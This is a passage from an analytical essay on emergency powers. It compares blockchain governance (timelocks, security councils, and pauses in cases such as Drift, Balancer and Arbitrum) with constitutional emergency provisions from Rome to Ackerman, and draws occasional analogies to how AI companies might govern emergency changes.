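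Ordinary upgrades are much slower, taking between 4 and 38 days after token holders' delegates approve them. An approved upgrade first waits three days, during which five guardians can veto it. Any two guardians can extend this wait to seven days. The upgrade then enters a review of up to 30 days, in which either the council, with six signatures, or the guardians must approve it. A 24-hour timelock follows.

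The guardians exercise their veto by sending a signed statement to the council's foundation. Council members must then withhold their approval, but only a legal contract binds them to do so, because the veto is not in the code.

### Lido's single-use pause and growing delay

Lido pools people's ether, the currency of Ethereum, and earns a return by staking it, which means locking it up to help run the network. Depositors receive a token called stETH that they can exchange for ether later. Holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on Lido's decisions, and they may have none of their own money in the pool.

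Lido's emergency pause, GateSeal, can be used only once. A committee can trigger it to pause certain contracts, such as the one that handles withdrawals, for a period fixed in advance. LDO holders then have to vote to install another. An unused GateSeal expires after a year at most. The single use prevents a committee from abusing its power twice, but it also leaves the committee unable to respond if a second attack soon follows the first.

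In 2025 Lido added Dual Governance, which lets depositors delay decisions made by LDO holders. Depositors who object to a decision lock their stETH in a contract. Most waiting periods give people the same time to leave however many want to, but Lido's gets longer as objectors lock more stETH. Under Lido's launch settings, the extra delay began at five days once objectors had locked 1% of all stETH and rose linearly to 45 days at 10%. If more than 10% was still locked after 45 days, LDO holders could not carry out any decisions until the objectors had withdrawn their ether.

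The delay can outlast the pause. If a pause lasts a week and objections have stretched the delay to a month, the pause will end before LDO holders can install a fix. Lido's developers solved this by providing for another committee that can prolong a pause while objections are holding up decisions, though this adds another group that has to be trusted.

### How L2BEAT grades exit time and councils

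Few users will study rules like these before depositing money. The research group L2BEAT studies them on users' behalf and grades rollups, which are networks like ZKsync that process transactions outside Ethereum and record the results there. It places each rollup in one of three stages.

At Stage 0, the operators can still change almost anything at will. Stage 1, as L2BEAT has applied it, requires that users get at least seven days to leave before an unwanted upgrade. A security council may skip the wait only if it has at least eight members, enough of them from outside the project, and requires 75% of its members to agree. At Stage 2, the wait rises to 30 days, and the council may skip it only for bugs that can be demonstrated on the blockchain itself, such as a network proving two contradictory results.

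L2BEAT can't force projects to comply, but they care about their grade. A guide that Lewellen co-wrote for OpenZeppelin is meant to help projects move from Stage 0 to Stage 1. It describes how Optimism, another rollup, can remove inactive council members without falling below the 75% requirement. The nine signatures ZKsync requires would be exactly 75% of a council of twelve, but its rules allow a council as small as nine, in which case every member would have to sign.

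The grades combine the length of the delay with who can bypass it, two facts that a project might prefer to advertise separately. A network with a 30-day delay is less safe than it sounds if three employees can bypass the delay.

### Breadth and authority

Elem and Talmon classify emergency powers by *scope* (how much an intervention affects) and *authority* (who can trigger it). They divide scope into five levels. Authority can rest with a *signer set* (a fixed group of keyholders), a *delegated body* (such as a council with a limited mandate), or a *governance process* (such as a full vote). The examples below are theirs.

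| Scope | What the intervention affects | Example | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Every service on a blockchain | Halt of BNB Chain, 2022 | Signer set |
| Asset | One currency, wherever people hold it | Tether's freezes of its dollar-linked currency | Signer set |
| Protocol | One whole service | Pauses by the guardians of Aave, a lending protocol | Delegated body |
| Module | One feature of a service | MakerDAO's pause of its exchange for the currency USDC, 2023 | Governance process |
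| Account | Particular users | Vote on funds stolen from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network, 2025 | Governance process |

The same levels exist in AI, from one user's account to a whole model. Elem and Talmon expected narrow interventions to disturb fewer bystanders but to need better tools and more evidence, which might have made them slower. In their data, interventions on accounts and modules contained the damage at least as often as those on whole protocols or networks, and were slightly faster at the median. This may be partly because teams choose a narrow response when they already understand the problem, so the data don't prove that narrowing a response speeds it up.

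A signer set and a delegated body can be hard to tell apart. The ENS council is technically a multisig like any other, but its mandate, election and fixed term make it a delegated body. Of these three features, only the term is in the code.

The classification also leaves out which actions the people in charge may take. A freeze of the whole ZKsync network and an emergency upgrade of it have the same scope, but only the upgrade can change the network's rules.

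## What happened when attacks met timelocks and emergency keys?

In most attacks on blockchain services, nobody uses an emergency power. Elem and Talmon excluded 104 of their 705 incidents because no such power could have helped, such as when a badly designed currency collapsed or a founder stole the money. People intervened in only 130 of the other 601, but these tended to be the larger incidents and accounted for $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion in losses.

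The table covers the 52 interventions for which Elem and Talmon could verify the timing and outcome.

| Who acted | Cases | Median time to containment | Average success | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of keyholders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Delegated council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Full vote | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

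The cases behind the figures don't support the conclusion that emergencies should go to a vote, although a reader might draw it from the success column alone.

### Why votes score highest

Each case has a success score, which appears to be the share of the money saved, and the table gives the average score. For example, thieves took $220 million from the exchange Cetus in May 2025. The operators of the Sui network, which Cetus runs on, froze $162 million of it, and the case scores 73%.

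In the Cetus theft, the operators froze the thief's two accounts before any vote by no longer processing transactions from them. A later vote, which is why Elem and Talmon count Cetus as a vote, approved taking the money back, with 90.9% of the voting stake in favor. Because the money was already frozen, the slow decision did little harm.

Two more of the five votes repaired damage after the event. Gnosis Chain took about 30 days to recover $9.4 million that others had already frozen, and in 2016 Ethereum's users agreed to rewrite its record after a theft from the first DAO. In the fourth vote, VeChain's community authorised a list of blocked accounts on its network after a theft in 2019. The fifth, in March 2023, is the clearest example of token holders dealing with an emergency in progress. They changed MakerDAO's exchange rules for USDC, a currency meant to be worth one dollar, when the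 currency's price slipped. No major protocol has shut itself down by a full vote in a crisis.

The comparison also leaves out most of the emergencies in which voting would have failed. If an attack takes everything in ten minutes, keyholders who pause the service half an hour later score close to zero. Nobody would hold a vote on stopping that attack, so it doesn't lower the average for votes. In March 2023 an attacker took $197 million from Euler, a lending protocol that had no emergency override. Elem and Talmon leave Euler out of the voting group because it recovered money by negotiating. Counting it as a failed vote with a score of zero would cut the average for votes, which covers only five cases, from 87.8% to 73.2%.

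Councils also did better than keyholders, and Elem and Talmon call delegation the "sweet spot" between speed and trust. They may be right, but nine cases are weak evidence. Protocols that can organise a council may also have better monitoring, or more money that is hard to steal quickly, and either could explain the difference.

The response times are easier to believe than the success scores, but they are measured from the first credible alert, while the time that matters to people whose money is at risk starts with the theft. After the theft of $625 million from the Ronin network in March 2022, nobody noticed for six days, and response times measured this way would leave out those days.

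Acting fast may still save little money. Cork, another protocol, paused its remaining markets within about an hour of an attack in May 2025, but the attacker had already emptied the targeted market. Radiant Capital's council took just under two hours to pause its lending service on several networks in October 2024, and $50 million was stolen. Among interventions that affected a whole protocol or network, the median success score was only 10%.

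### Attackers who won the vote

The attacker used borrowed votes to take over Beanstalk's emergency channel, but first had to get through the 24-hour wait without alarming anyone. To do this, the attacker hid the program that would take the money. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, the proposal gave only the address where the program would later appear, so people could see the proposal but couldn't read the code it would run.

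The attacker published the program only in the transaction that carried out the theft. A rule against proposals that call unpublished code would have made the 24-hour wait more useful. *SoK* puts the attacker's profit at about $76 million, well under half the damage. Afterwards, Beanstalk put a multisig in charge, so people had to approve changes before the code carried them out.

An attacker can also buy the votes. In November 2023 someone spent ten hours buying the voting tokens of Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned investment protocol whose timelock contract still held assets. The buyer proposed taking control of the timelock, voted for the proposal and then sold the tokens. One of the founders called on users to vote against it, and they narrowly defeated it.

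Cancelling the proposal would have been easier. Anyone could have done so once the attacker had sold the tokens, because the proposer's voting power was then below the required minimum. Nobody did, apparently because they didn't know they could.

Within a week, a second attacker bought more tokens than the first, and this time the defenders didn't have enough votes. Their only protection was a proposal they had made a day earlier to lock everyone out of the assets permanently. It would take effect before the attacker's proposal, and the attacker had bought the tokens too late to vote on it. Neither side wanted the assets locked, so they negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions. The attacker withdrew the attack proposal for about $10,000, and former contributors took control of the timelock through a multisig.

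The delay helped the defenders by giving them time to organise and bargain, but nobody had the authority to veto the attack, so they had to threaten to destroy the assets. *SoK* found that most of the 28 incidents it examined exploited human or economic weaknesses in how DAOs make decisions. Security audits mostly look for faulty code, so a DAO can pass an audit and still be cheap to take over.

### How few people can decide a vote

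Madhwal and colleagues found that the largest delegate's median share of delegated votes is about 42%, and that two delegates together hold more than half in the median DAO. A vote may therefore depend on as few people as a two-key multisig and take a week longer, even though votes are supposed to be safer because so many people take part. A two-key multisig would look reckless for a large treasury.

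*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found that one delegate held half the delegated votes in ENS, while passing half took 13 delegates in Compound and 16 in Uniswap, a large exchange. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that the biggest voter accounted for 46% of the votes cast, on average.

This doesn't prove that the biggest delegates control the outcome, since other members can vote against them and token holders can take back the votes they delegated. But voting power could be more concentrated than it looks, because one person may hold several of the accounts that Madhwal and colleagues counted separately.

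Low turnout makes the problem worse. In the median DAO, recent proposals drew votes equal to about 4% of all tokens. In 11 of the 54 DAOs in the full sample, the quorum was higher than the total votes holders had delegated, so no proposal could pass unless they delegated more. A DAO in that position can't use a vote to stop an attack or repair the damage. Lowering the quorum would help, but it would also make attacks with borrowed tokens easier.

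*SoK* points out that delegates may be cheaper to bribe than token owners, because they vote with other people's tokens and lose little if an attack destroys the tokens' value. The main deterrents are the risk of prosecution and the damage to their reputations, since many delegates are publicly known.

Large voters can also disagree with everyone else about whether there is an emergency. In February 2025 Sky (formerly MakerDAO) hurried through a vote that loosened the terms for borrowing against its own voting token. Supporters said the change would head off a hostile takeover. Critics doubted that anyone was attacking and objected that the new terms suited large holders who borrow against their tokens. The vote's passing didn't settle whether the danger was real, and an urgent vote gives people less time to look into that question than an ordinary one.

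### When nobody can press pause

Compound's 2021 leak resulted from a faulty upgrade and a week-long wait for the repair, not from an attack. Madhwal and colleagues use the case to distinguish the power to intervene from the power to reverse what has happened. A guardian able to pause the reward payments could have limited the loss but could not have recovered tokens already paid out.

Aave handled a similar risk better in November 2023. After somebody found a vulnerability, Aave paused the affected markets, then restored them through its ordinary votes. Emergency pauses and ordinary votes are meant to work together this way, though Madhwal and colleagues chose the case as an illustration and don't claim it is typical.

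The attack on Balancer shows what can happen when a pause power expires. Its developers could pause each pool of money only during a fixed period. After that, nobody could interfere, which reassured users who worried about the developers' power. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in these pools. The team paused newer pools after Hypernative, a monitoring company, detected the attack, but it could do nothing for older pools whose pause periods had ended, and the attacker drained them. Elem and Talmon, citing Balancer's post-mortem, put the theft at $94.8 million and the money recovered or protected at $45.7 million.

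This is close to a fair test, because the same attack hit pools with and without a working pause. It doesn't show how much a pause would have saved in the older pools, which depends on what the attacker had taken before the alarm. But those pools couldn't be paused at all, only because of a date the developers had picked years before anyone knew of the flaw.

Elem and Talmon would let a pause power expire only once the code has passed a security milestone. Their examples are a mathematical proof that the code does what it should and a long period in which people paid to look for bugs find nothing critical. The second milestone seems weak, since Balancer's flaw went unexploited until after the pause periods had ended. Elem and Talmon also recommend that councils seek regular renewal of their powers. But a renewal can come late, as it did for Compound's guardian, or fail, as it did for the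 first ENS council.

### One theft, several emergency powers

The attack on Balancer spread to other services, which had different emergency powers. The company behind the Sonic network froze the suspected accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked ordinary transfers, but the attacker could still sign a permission that let another account collect the money. The attacker took about 78.5% of the funds this way.

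StakeWise, a staking service, had a far stronger power. The core team was only one of seven stakeholders in its emergency multisig. These stakeholders recovered $20.7 million by destroying tokens in the thief's account and issuing replacements to an account the DAO controlled. They could presumably have done the same to an honest user. After the rescue, the team started a vote on giving up the power.

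Elem and Talmon treat that vote as evidence that people judge an emergency power partly by what its holders do afterwards. If StakeWise gives up the power and another theft occurs, it will need another way to recover the money. The case for giving up the power is stronger if StakeWise can keep a narrower one, such as a pause, for the next attack.

Gnosis Chain split the work between two groups. A board that supervises the bridge, which moves currencies between networks, temporarily stopped several major currencies from leaving. The community then took a month to agree on recovering the $9.4 million. The stop disrupted everyone who wanted to move those currencies, but it could end as soon as the danger had passed. Recovering the money meant changing the network's record, which was harder to undo and set a precedent, so there was more reason to ask the whole community.

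### Two signatures were enough at Drift

On 1 April 2026 a thief stole about $280 million from Drift, a trading protocol on the Solana network, by gaining control of the security council meant to protect it. Drift's statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) and Garcia's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026), describes a "rapid takeover" of the council's administrative powers.

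The details come from outside security companies. The attacker tricked two of the council's five members into signing harmful transactions in advance, according to BlockSec, which worked largely from public blockchain data because Drift had not yet published a full post-mortem. A signed transaction on Solana normally expires quickly, but the attacker used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a transaction valid until somebody submits it. The attacker then held the signed transactions until everything was ready.

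Two transactions in quick succession then gave the attacker full control of Drift. The attacker made the protocol accept a worthless token as collateral, inflated the token's price and loosened the withdrawal limits. The attacker then borrowed real money against that collateral.

QuillAudits, a company that sells blockchain monitoring, says that five days before the theft Drift moved to a council in which any two of five members could act, with no timelock. It argues that monitoring would have flagged both this change and the attacker's preparations, which began on 23 March. The company has an interest in saying so, but the preparations took place on a public blockchain, and an alert would have given Drift several days to ask its members what they had signed.

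At Drift, two signatures were enough to hand over the whole protocol. A timelock on that transfer of control might have stopped the theft if somebody had been watching and able to cancel it. The timelock would not have needed to delay an emergency pause. Elem and Talmon report that the lending protocol Liqwid has a switch that lets one team member halt its markets within 5 to 15 minutes. A thief with access to that switch could disrupt the service but not take control of it.

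Requiring more signatures would also have helped, though perhaps less than it seems, because members who trust the same message or software can all fall for the same trick. If approvals had expired after an hour, the attacker could not have collected signatures and waited to use them. Expiring approvals also make sense for an AI company that lets two executives approve an emergency change to a model, since an approval given for one situation could otherwise be used in another.

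### The Arbitrum freeze

Arbitrum's council used a similarly broad power to take money back from a thief. On 18 April 2026, somebody stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, which issues a token backed by ether. Some of the ether ended up on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. The council froze 30,766 ether there, worth about $71 million, roughly a quarter of the theft, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

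The freeze came late on 20 April, New York time. (Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates it to the 21st, but The Block's report went online shortly after midnight on the 21st.) The response took about two days, far longer than the median for councils. It worked because the thief had left this part of the money where it was.

The council did more than "freeze" the thief's ether. It replaced one of the network's core contracts with a version that could send transactions in another account's name, used that version to move the ether without the thief's key, and then restored the original contract, all in a single step. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's token holders could release the ether from its new address.

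People on Arbitrum's forum mostly welcomed the result but disagreed about the council's power. One participant praised the council for acting within a narrow scope and leaving the release to token holders. Another pointed out that nine of the council's twelve members could use the same method against any account. Both had a point, since the council had acted narrowly but the code did not require it to. Several participants asked for published rules on when the council may act this way, who may request it and what it must disclose afterwards.

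Releasing the money took much longer than seizing it. On 25 April, Aave Labs and others proposed using it to compensate the victims, and token holders supported this in a preliminary vote. The binding procedure still required a three-day delay, a vote of 14 to 16 days and then further steps, as Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* explains.

On 1 May, creditors holding court judgments against North Korea served a notice on the DAO to stop it from moving the ether. Bankless links the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. A week later, a judge in New York allowed a vote on transferring the ether to an Aave company, which would have to hold it until the court decided what to do with it. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) set out a revised proposal for the transfer. By seizing the ether, the council had made it possible for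 people with a competing claim to pursue it, and the DAO could not settle who should get it under its own rules.

The victims also had a relief fund besides the frozen money. Other protocols and their founders had put together more than $300 million for it by 30 April, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. That was more than the thief had taken, and the court had not yet held a hearing.

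The council used its powers again that autumn to recover about $30 million linked to a hack of the exchange Binance, according to Brooks's *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026). Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written news report, dates the action to 30 October and describes the same technique of temporarily replacing a contract. Token holders again had to vote on releasing the money, and by early December the vote had passed its quorum, with 160.6 million tokens in favour against a required 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The council had already decided on its own whose money to take, so token holders had a say only in where it went.

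## How do constitutions confine emergency powers?

Arbitrum's council decided there was an emergency and then acted on its own decision. The Roman Republic gave these two jobs to different people, and many later writers on emergency powers have taken it as their model.

### The Roman dictator

Two elected consuls governed Rome for a year at a time, and each could veto the other. In a crisis, the Senate could ask them to appoint a dictator, who then outranked everyone, including the consuls. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) points out that a consul could not appoint himself. Declaring an emergency therefore reduced the consuls' own power, so they had good reason not to do it lightly. A chief executive who can declare an emergency and then use the extra powers has the opposite incentive.

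The Roman dictator received a particular task, such as fighting off an invasion, and custom obliged him to resign once he had finished it. The Senate kept control of the money, and he could not start an offensive war. Ackerman adds that nobody could serve for more than six months, and that none of the roughly ninety dictators broke this rule.

Rome's six-month limit on dictatorships seems to have been quite loose. According to van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship*, six of the 94 recorded dictators appear to have stayed well beyond six months, and the surviving sources mention no controversy about it. Seven of the 94 passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government rather than restoring the old order. Even so, no source reports an abuse of the office before the first century BC. Van den Berge thinks custom probably explains this better than law does. Romans thought of *fides*,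 or good faith, as both a legal duty and a goddess with her own temple.

Roman dictators customarily stepped down once they had done their job, but this custom did not survive long disuse of the office. After 202 BC Rome went 120 years without a dictator. Sulla then revived the office and used it against his personal enemies in the city, and Julius Caesar eventually became dictator for life. Both men had loyal armies that would have threatened any constitution, but it also mattered that no Roman alive when Sulla took office had seen a dictator do the job and step down. The companies that build powerful AI have only a few years of custom to draw on, so they need written limits more than Rome did.

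Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, treat Rome as the model for emergency clauses in modern constitutions, but observe that established democracies now rarely use those clauses. Legislatures in these countries usually pass ordinary statutes that give the executive extra powers for a limited time. These statutes leave the rest of the constitution in force, but a simple majority can often extend the powers or make them permanent.

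### Can anyone write rules for the unforeseen?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, thought that lawmakers couldn't list every possible emergency in advance, or the measures each one would require. In his view, a constitution could at most name the person who decides. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). But someone who can suspend the rules is above them, so any limits on that person last only as long as he or she accepts them.

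A constitution can specify who declares an emergency, who acts, when the power ends and who may renew it, without predicting what the emergency will be. Rome had no fixed definition of an emergency but still barred consuls from appointing themselves dictator. Schmitt was right that nobody can define every emergency, but it doesn't follow that a constitution can't confine emergency powers. The Ethereum Name Service had the same difficulty with its security council, because its code could not distinguish an attack from a policy dispute.

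Lazar (2009), in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, replies that even the most extreme constitutional emergency powers never subject a state entirely to one person's will. Someone who orders an illegal arrest still needs police officers to make it, a jail to hold the prisoner and money to pay for both. Schmitt could answer that a ruler with a loyal army can ignore these limits, as Caesar did. But such a ruler can ignore ordinary law too, so the weakness is not specific to emergency rules.

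### Ackerman's rising threshold

Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that terrorism did not threaten the survival of established Western democracies, but that frightened politicians could pass restrictions that would outlast the danger. His main remedy is a *rising threshold*, a rule that each extension of an emergency needs more consent than the last.

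The executive could act alone for a week if the legislature is in session, and for two weeks at most if it isn't. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. The table applies these rules to an attack on 1 January, assuming a single 100-seat legislature that is in session and grants the shorter first extension.

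| Date | Votes needed to continue | Votes against that end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | None, as the executive acts alone | – |
| 8 January | 51 | 50 |
| 8 March | 60 | 41 |
| 8 May | 70 | 31 |
| 8 July | 80 | 21 |

Suppose that 90 members vote to continue in January, 72 in March and 66 in May. The emergency ends on 8 May, although almost two thirds of the legislature voted to keep it. If support stays at 75 instead, the emergency lasts until 8 July, just over six months after the attack.

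Under Ackerman's proposal, the government couldn't let the emergency lapse and start again with a simple majority, because the threshold for a new emergency would fall only as fast as it had risen. In the first example, a new emergency would need 70 votes until July and then 60 until September.

The rule should also affect how legislators and the executive behave before the threshold ends the emergency. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it early on, when it will pass anyway, and oppose it later without looking weak on terrorism. An executive who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers with restraint, but also a reason to hide mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. The committees would report to the legislature before each vote, and an opposition-led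 inquiry would publish its findings within a year of the emergency's end.

Enough legislators might be willing to block an extension that needed 80% of the vote. In the US House of Representatives, that would take 88 of the 435 members. Ackerman cites an American Civil Liberties Union scorecard of fifteen House votes on civil liberties, in which 115 members sided with the organisation at least 80% of the time. But the same House passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the September 11 attacks, by an overwhelming margin, so members who usually defend civil liberties may not do so when they are frightened.

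In South Africa's simpler version, a simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once for up to three months. Every later extension needs 60% of the National Assembly. Such a threshold protects the minority only if no single party can win that share of the seats. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats (66.5%) in 1999, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any opposition votes.

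Poland limits a state of emergency to 90 days, with a single extension of 60. Ackerman thinks this invites officials to break the law if the danger lasts longer. Germany's highest state of emergency, which is for an armed attack, lasts until both houses vote to end it. If the German parliament does nothing, the emergency continues, whereas under Ackerman's rule it would end.

Ackerman would allow a government to declare an emergency only after an actual attack. Security services always report serious threats, so if a "clear and present danger" were enough, a government could declare an emergency almost whenever it liked. This condition suits AI less well, because waiting until a thief has copied a model's weights would be too late to prevent the theft. A company could instead let staff act on a warning, but only to stop something, and only for a few hours unless somebody else confirmed the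 danger.

### What a rising threshold leaves open

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrust talk of setting the constitution aside in times of grave peril, even to protect it. A separate set of emergency rules may tempt governments to use it. Ackerman admits that officials could invoke such rules for "middling crises" that they now handle under ordinary criminal law. He answers that attacks will come too often for courts to repair the damage between them, as courts have sometimes done over decades.

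Ferejohn and Pasquino's observation about ordinary statutes is a more serious problem for Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority each time an emergency is extended. A government that can't get 70 percent of the vote to extend an emergency may still get a simple majority for a permanent law that grants much the same powers. The rising threshold would work only if courts or the constitution kept such powers out of ordinary legislation.

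A minority could also end an emergency too soon. This matters less for terrorism, where another attack would presumably restore the votes for emergency powers, than for dangers that don't fade. If a model reliably helps people make biological weapons, it will be just as dangerous in the eighth month as in the first. A rising vote threshold for keeping it offline makes sense only if the ordinary procedure can reach a lasting decision in the meantime.

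### Breaking the law and owning up

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, proposes leaving the law unchanged and letting officials break it when they believe public safety requires it. They must openly admit what they did. The public then decides whether to approve the act or let the official face the legal consequences. Because officials can't be sure of approval in advance, Gross expects them to think hard before acting.

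The attraction of making governments seek forgiveness for illegal emergency measures is that courts don't have to bend the law to allow them. In 1944, the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes in *Korematsu v. United States*. Congress compensated the detainees in 1988, but in 2004 Ackerman still worried that the court might extend the ruling to Arab Americans after another attack. If the judges had called the policy illegal and left the government to seek forgiveness, they would not have set that precedent.

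The same case also shows the proposal's weakness. The American public in 1944 would very likely have forgiven the government, because most voters were not losing their homes. Ackerman also objects that once officials treat lawbreaking as a virtue, they may stir up more panic and use it to make arbitrary rule permanent. Van den Berge finds a middle way in Rome, where officials could overstep a formal rule but remained bound by the principles of justice behind it. This approach depends on a shared sense of those principles, which is hard to create on demand.

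Gross's model works better when the illegal act is easy to reverse. Suppose a chatbot is giving out dangerous instructions, and an engineer shuts it down at 3 a.m. without the authority to do so, then tells management in the morning. The company can switch the chatbot back on and decide whether to thank or discipline the engineer. If the engineer had instead published the model's weights to expose the danger, nobody could take them back, so a later judgement would affect only the engineer.

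### Is politics the real limit?

Posner and Vermeule, in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), think the search for better legal limits is largely futile. They argue that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world, and that political and cultural restraints have done more than any law to prevent dictatorship. According to a review in Law & Liberty, their evidence includes the War Powers Act of 1973, which was meant to limit the president's use of the armed forces but, in their view, has no practical force. The main law on how federal agencies make decisions has lasted longer, but they think this is because it is flexible enough to let the government do whatever it needs to.

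Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Executive Unbound* argues instead that that flexibility has strengthened the courts, because vague legal standards let judges examine an agency's decision as strictly as they like. A Lawfare review considers the book's title wrong because, by the book's own account, politics still binds the president.

*Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq, 2012) opens with a White House meeting during the financial crisis, on 25 September 2008, less than two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve had already used its existing powers to make an emergency loan to the insurer AIG, but the administration's $700 billion rescue plan needed an act of Congress. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October.

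Posner and Vermeule can fairly say that Congress gave the executive most of what it wanted within two weeks. But under the law, the executive could take only some measures alone and needed a vote for others, and it lost the first vote. Legal limits seem to have worked here by forcing a political argument, though they did not determine its result.

Political limits also depend on legal ones. Voters can punish a president only if elections take place on time, and journalists can report an abuse only if the government can't censor them. A president who could change the rules on elections and censorship during an emergency would escape both kinds of limit.

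Politics is a weaker substitute for legal limits inside an AI company, because its managers do not face the voters who would suffer from a dangerous model. Employees may resign and customers may leave, but only if they find out what happened. Even if Posner and Vermeule are right that politics restrains presidents, a company would still need rules that put its emergency decisions before someone who can punish bad ones.

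### Amendments that have to survive an election

Mandatory delays also protect some constitutions from hasty changes. In Sweden, parliament must pass the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. The proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before the election, so a government can't announce a change shortly beforehand.

This does more than a timelock can, because it gives voters time to notice an amendment and an election in which they can stop it by replacing the people who made the decision.

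Spain has a stricter procedure for changing the most important parts of its constitution. Two thirds of each house must approve the change, and parliament is then dissolved immediately. Two thirds of each newly elected house must approve it again before it goes to a referendum. Legislators who start this process therefore have to give up their seats and face an election, much as Roman consuls had to accept a superior when they appointed a dictator.

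Finland has a faster procedure for urgent constitutional amendments. Its parliament normally holds a proposed amendment over until after an election, and the new parliament must then pass it by a two-thirds majority. But if five sixths of the votes cast declare the proposal urgent, the sitting parliament can pass it by two thirds without waiting. Parliament used this procedure in 2018 to allow new intelligence laws. Like Jefferson's plan for American bills, the Finnish rule requires a larger majority for faster passage.

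An election between two votes is an imperfect check, because people vote mostly on other matters, and a party that is sure of winning can treat the second vote as a formality. An AI company could likewise require two board votes, with an election of directors in between, before weakening its safety framework in any way. That would help only if the managers who want the change don't also control the election.

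### Keeping the limits out of reach

Several constitutions forbid amendments during an emergency. Article 169 of Spain's constitution prohibits beginning an amendment in wartime or during a state of alarm, emergency or siege. Portugal's Article 289 prohibits any act of constitutional revision during a state of siege or emergency. The Portuguese wording is stricter because the Spanish article prohibits only starting an amendment, so parliament could arguably finish one already under way.

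These bans rest on the principle that an emergency power may not be used to change the rules that limit it. With Ackerman's numbers, an emergency that needs 70 votes to continue ends if only 66 members vote for it. If the same 66 could first vote to lower the threshold to 60, the limit would not stop them. Similarly, anyone who wants to shorten the delay in OpenZeppelin's timelock has to wait out the existing delay first.

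Other rules besides the expiry date also need protection from change during an emergency. According to Ackerman, Poland forbids changing its constitution, election laws or statutes on emergency measures during an emergency. Germany protects the status and work of its constitutional court, which might have to rule against the government. Ackerman would also ban censorship. He argues that if the government could silence the opposition, opposition members would want to end even a necessary state of emergency so they could be heard again.

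Election dates are harder to settle. Poland's constitution bars elections during an emergency and for 90 days afterwards, which prevents a government from exploiting panic to win a new term. But the delay also keeps that government in office longer, giving it a reason to prolong the emergency. Ackerman suggests that a constitution might allow an 80% majority to postpone an election once, by six months.

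A complete ban on amendments also blocks useful changes. While Spain was under a state of alarm because of Covid-19, from October 2020 to May 2021, nobody could begin an amendment, even one that was unrelated to the emergency or would have closed a loophole in the emergency powers. A ban only on loosening the limits on emergency powers would avoid this problem, although people would sometimes disagree about which changes loosen them.

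The holder of an emergency power can also escape its limits by blocking changes to them. Compound's guardian, for example, could veto its own removal. The Ethereum Name Service avoided this problem by giving its first council's emergency power an end date that the council could not cancel.

An AI company could let two engineers restore the last approved version of a chatbot's system prompt at any hour. A separate file that those engineers can't edit would list who is allowed to do this and set the deadline for somebody else to review what they did. Any change to that file would require the ordinary procedure, including its full waiting period, even during an incident.

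## How often are emergency powers abused, and what has stopped it?

Nine out of ten modern constitutions have rules for emergencies, so researchers can compare what governments are allowed to do with what they did. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) collected 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115, about 13%, as unlawful. A later version in a book, with the same title (2024), describes three ways a government can break the law: it can declare an emergency without the right to do so, ignore the constitution during the emergency, or keep the emergency going too long.

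The 13% figure is only a rough measure of abuse. It leaves out lawful emergencies that serve a bad purpose or that a compliant parliament renews for decades, but it may include governments that faced a real danger and got the procedure wrong.

### Who breaks the rules, and when

Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies, and unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely in countries with a better rule of law.

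Part of the explanation may be that an autocrat rarely needs to break a constitution written to suit him. But Bjørnskov and Voigt also found more unlawful behaviour where the constitution gave the government wider emergency powers, which is surprising because wider powers should be harder to exceed. Perhaps governments with wide discretion stop checking whether they are within its limits.

Bjørnskov and colleagues also report that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional in countries where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. A government that skips the second chamber breaks the law only where the law requires its approval, so each added safeguard creates another way to act unlawfully. The result therefore doesn't show that second chambers make governments behave worse.

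Making emergencies harder to declare may also do less to prevent abuse than one would hope. In separate work on why governments declare emergencies, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that easier rules led to more declarations over natural disasters, but not over political turmoil. Stricter rules apparently don't deter a government that feels threatened by its opponents.

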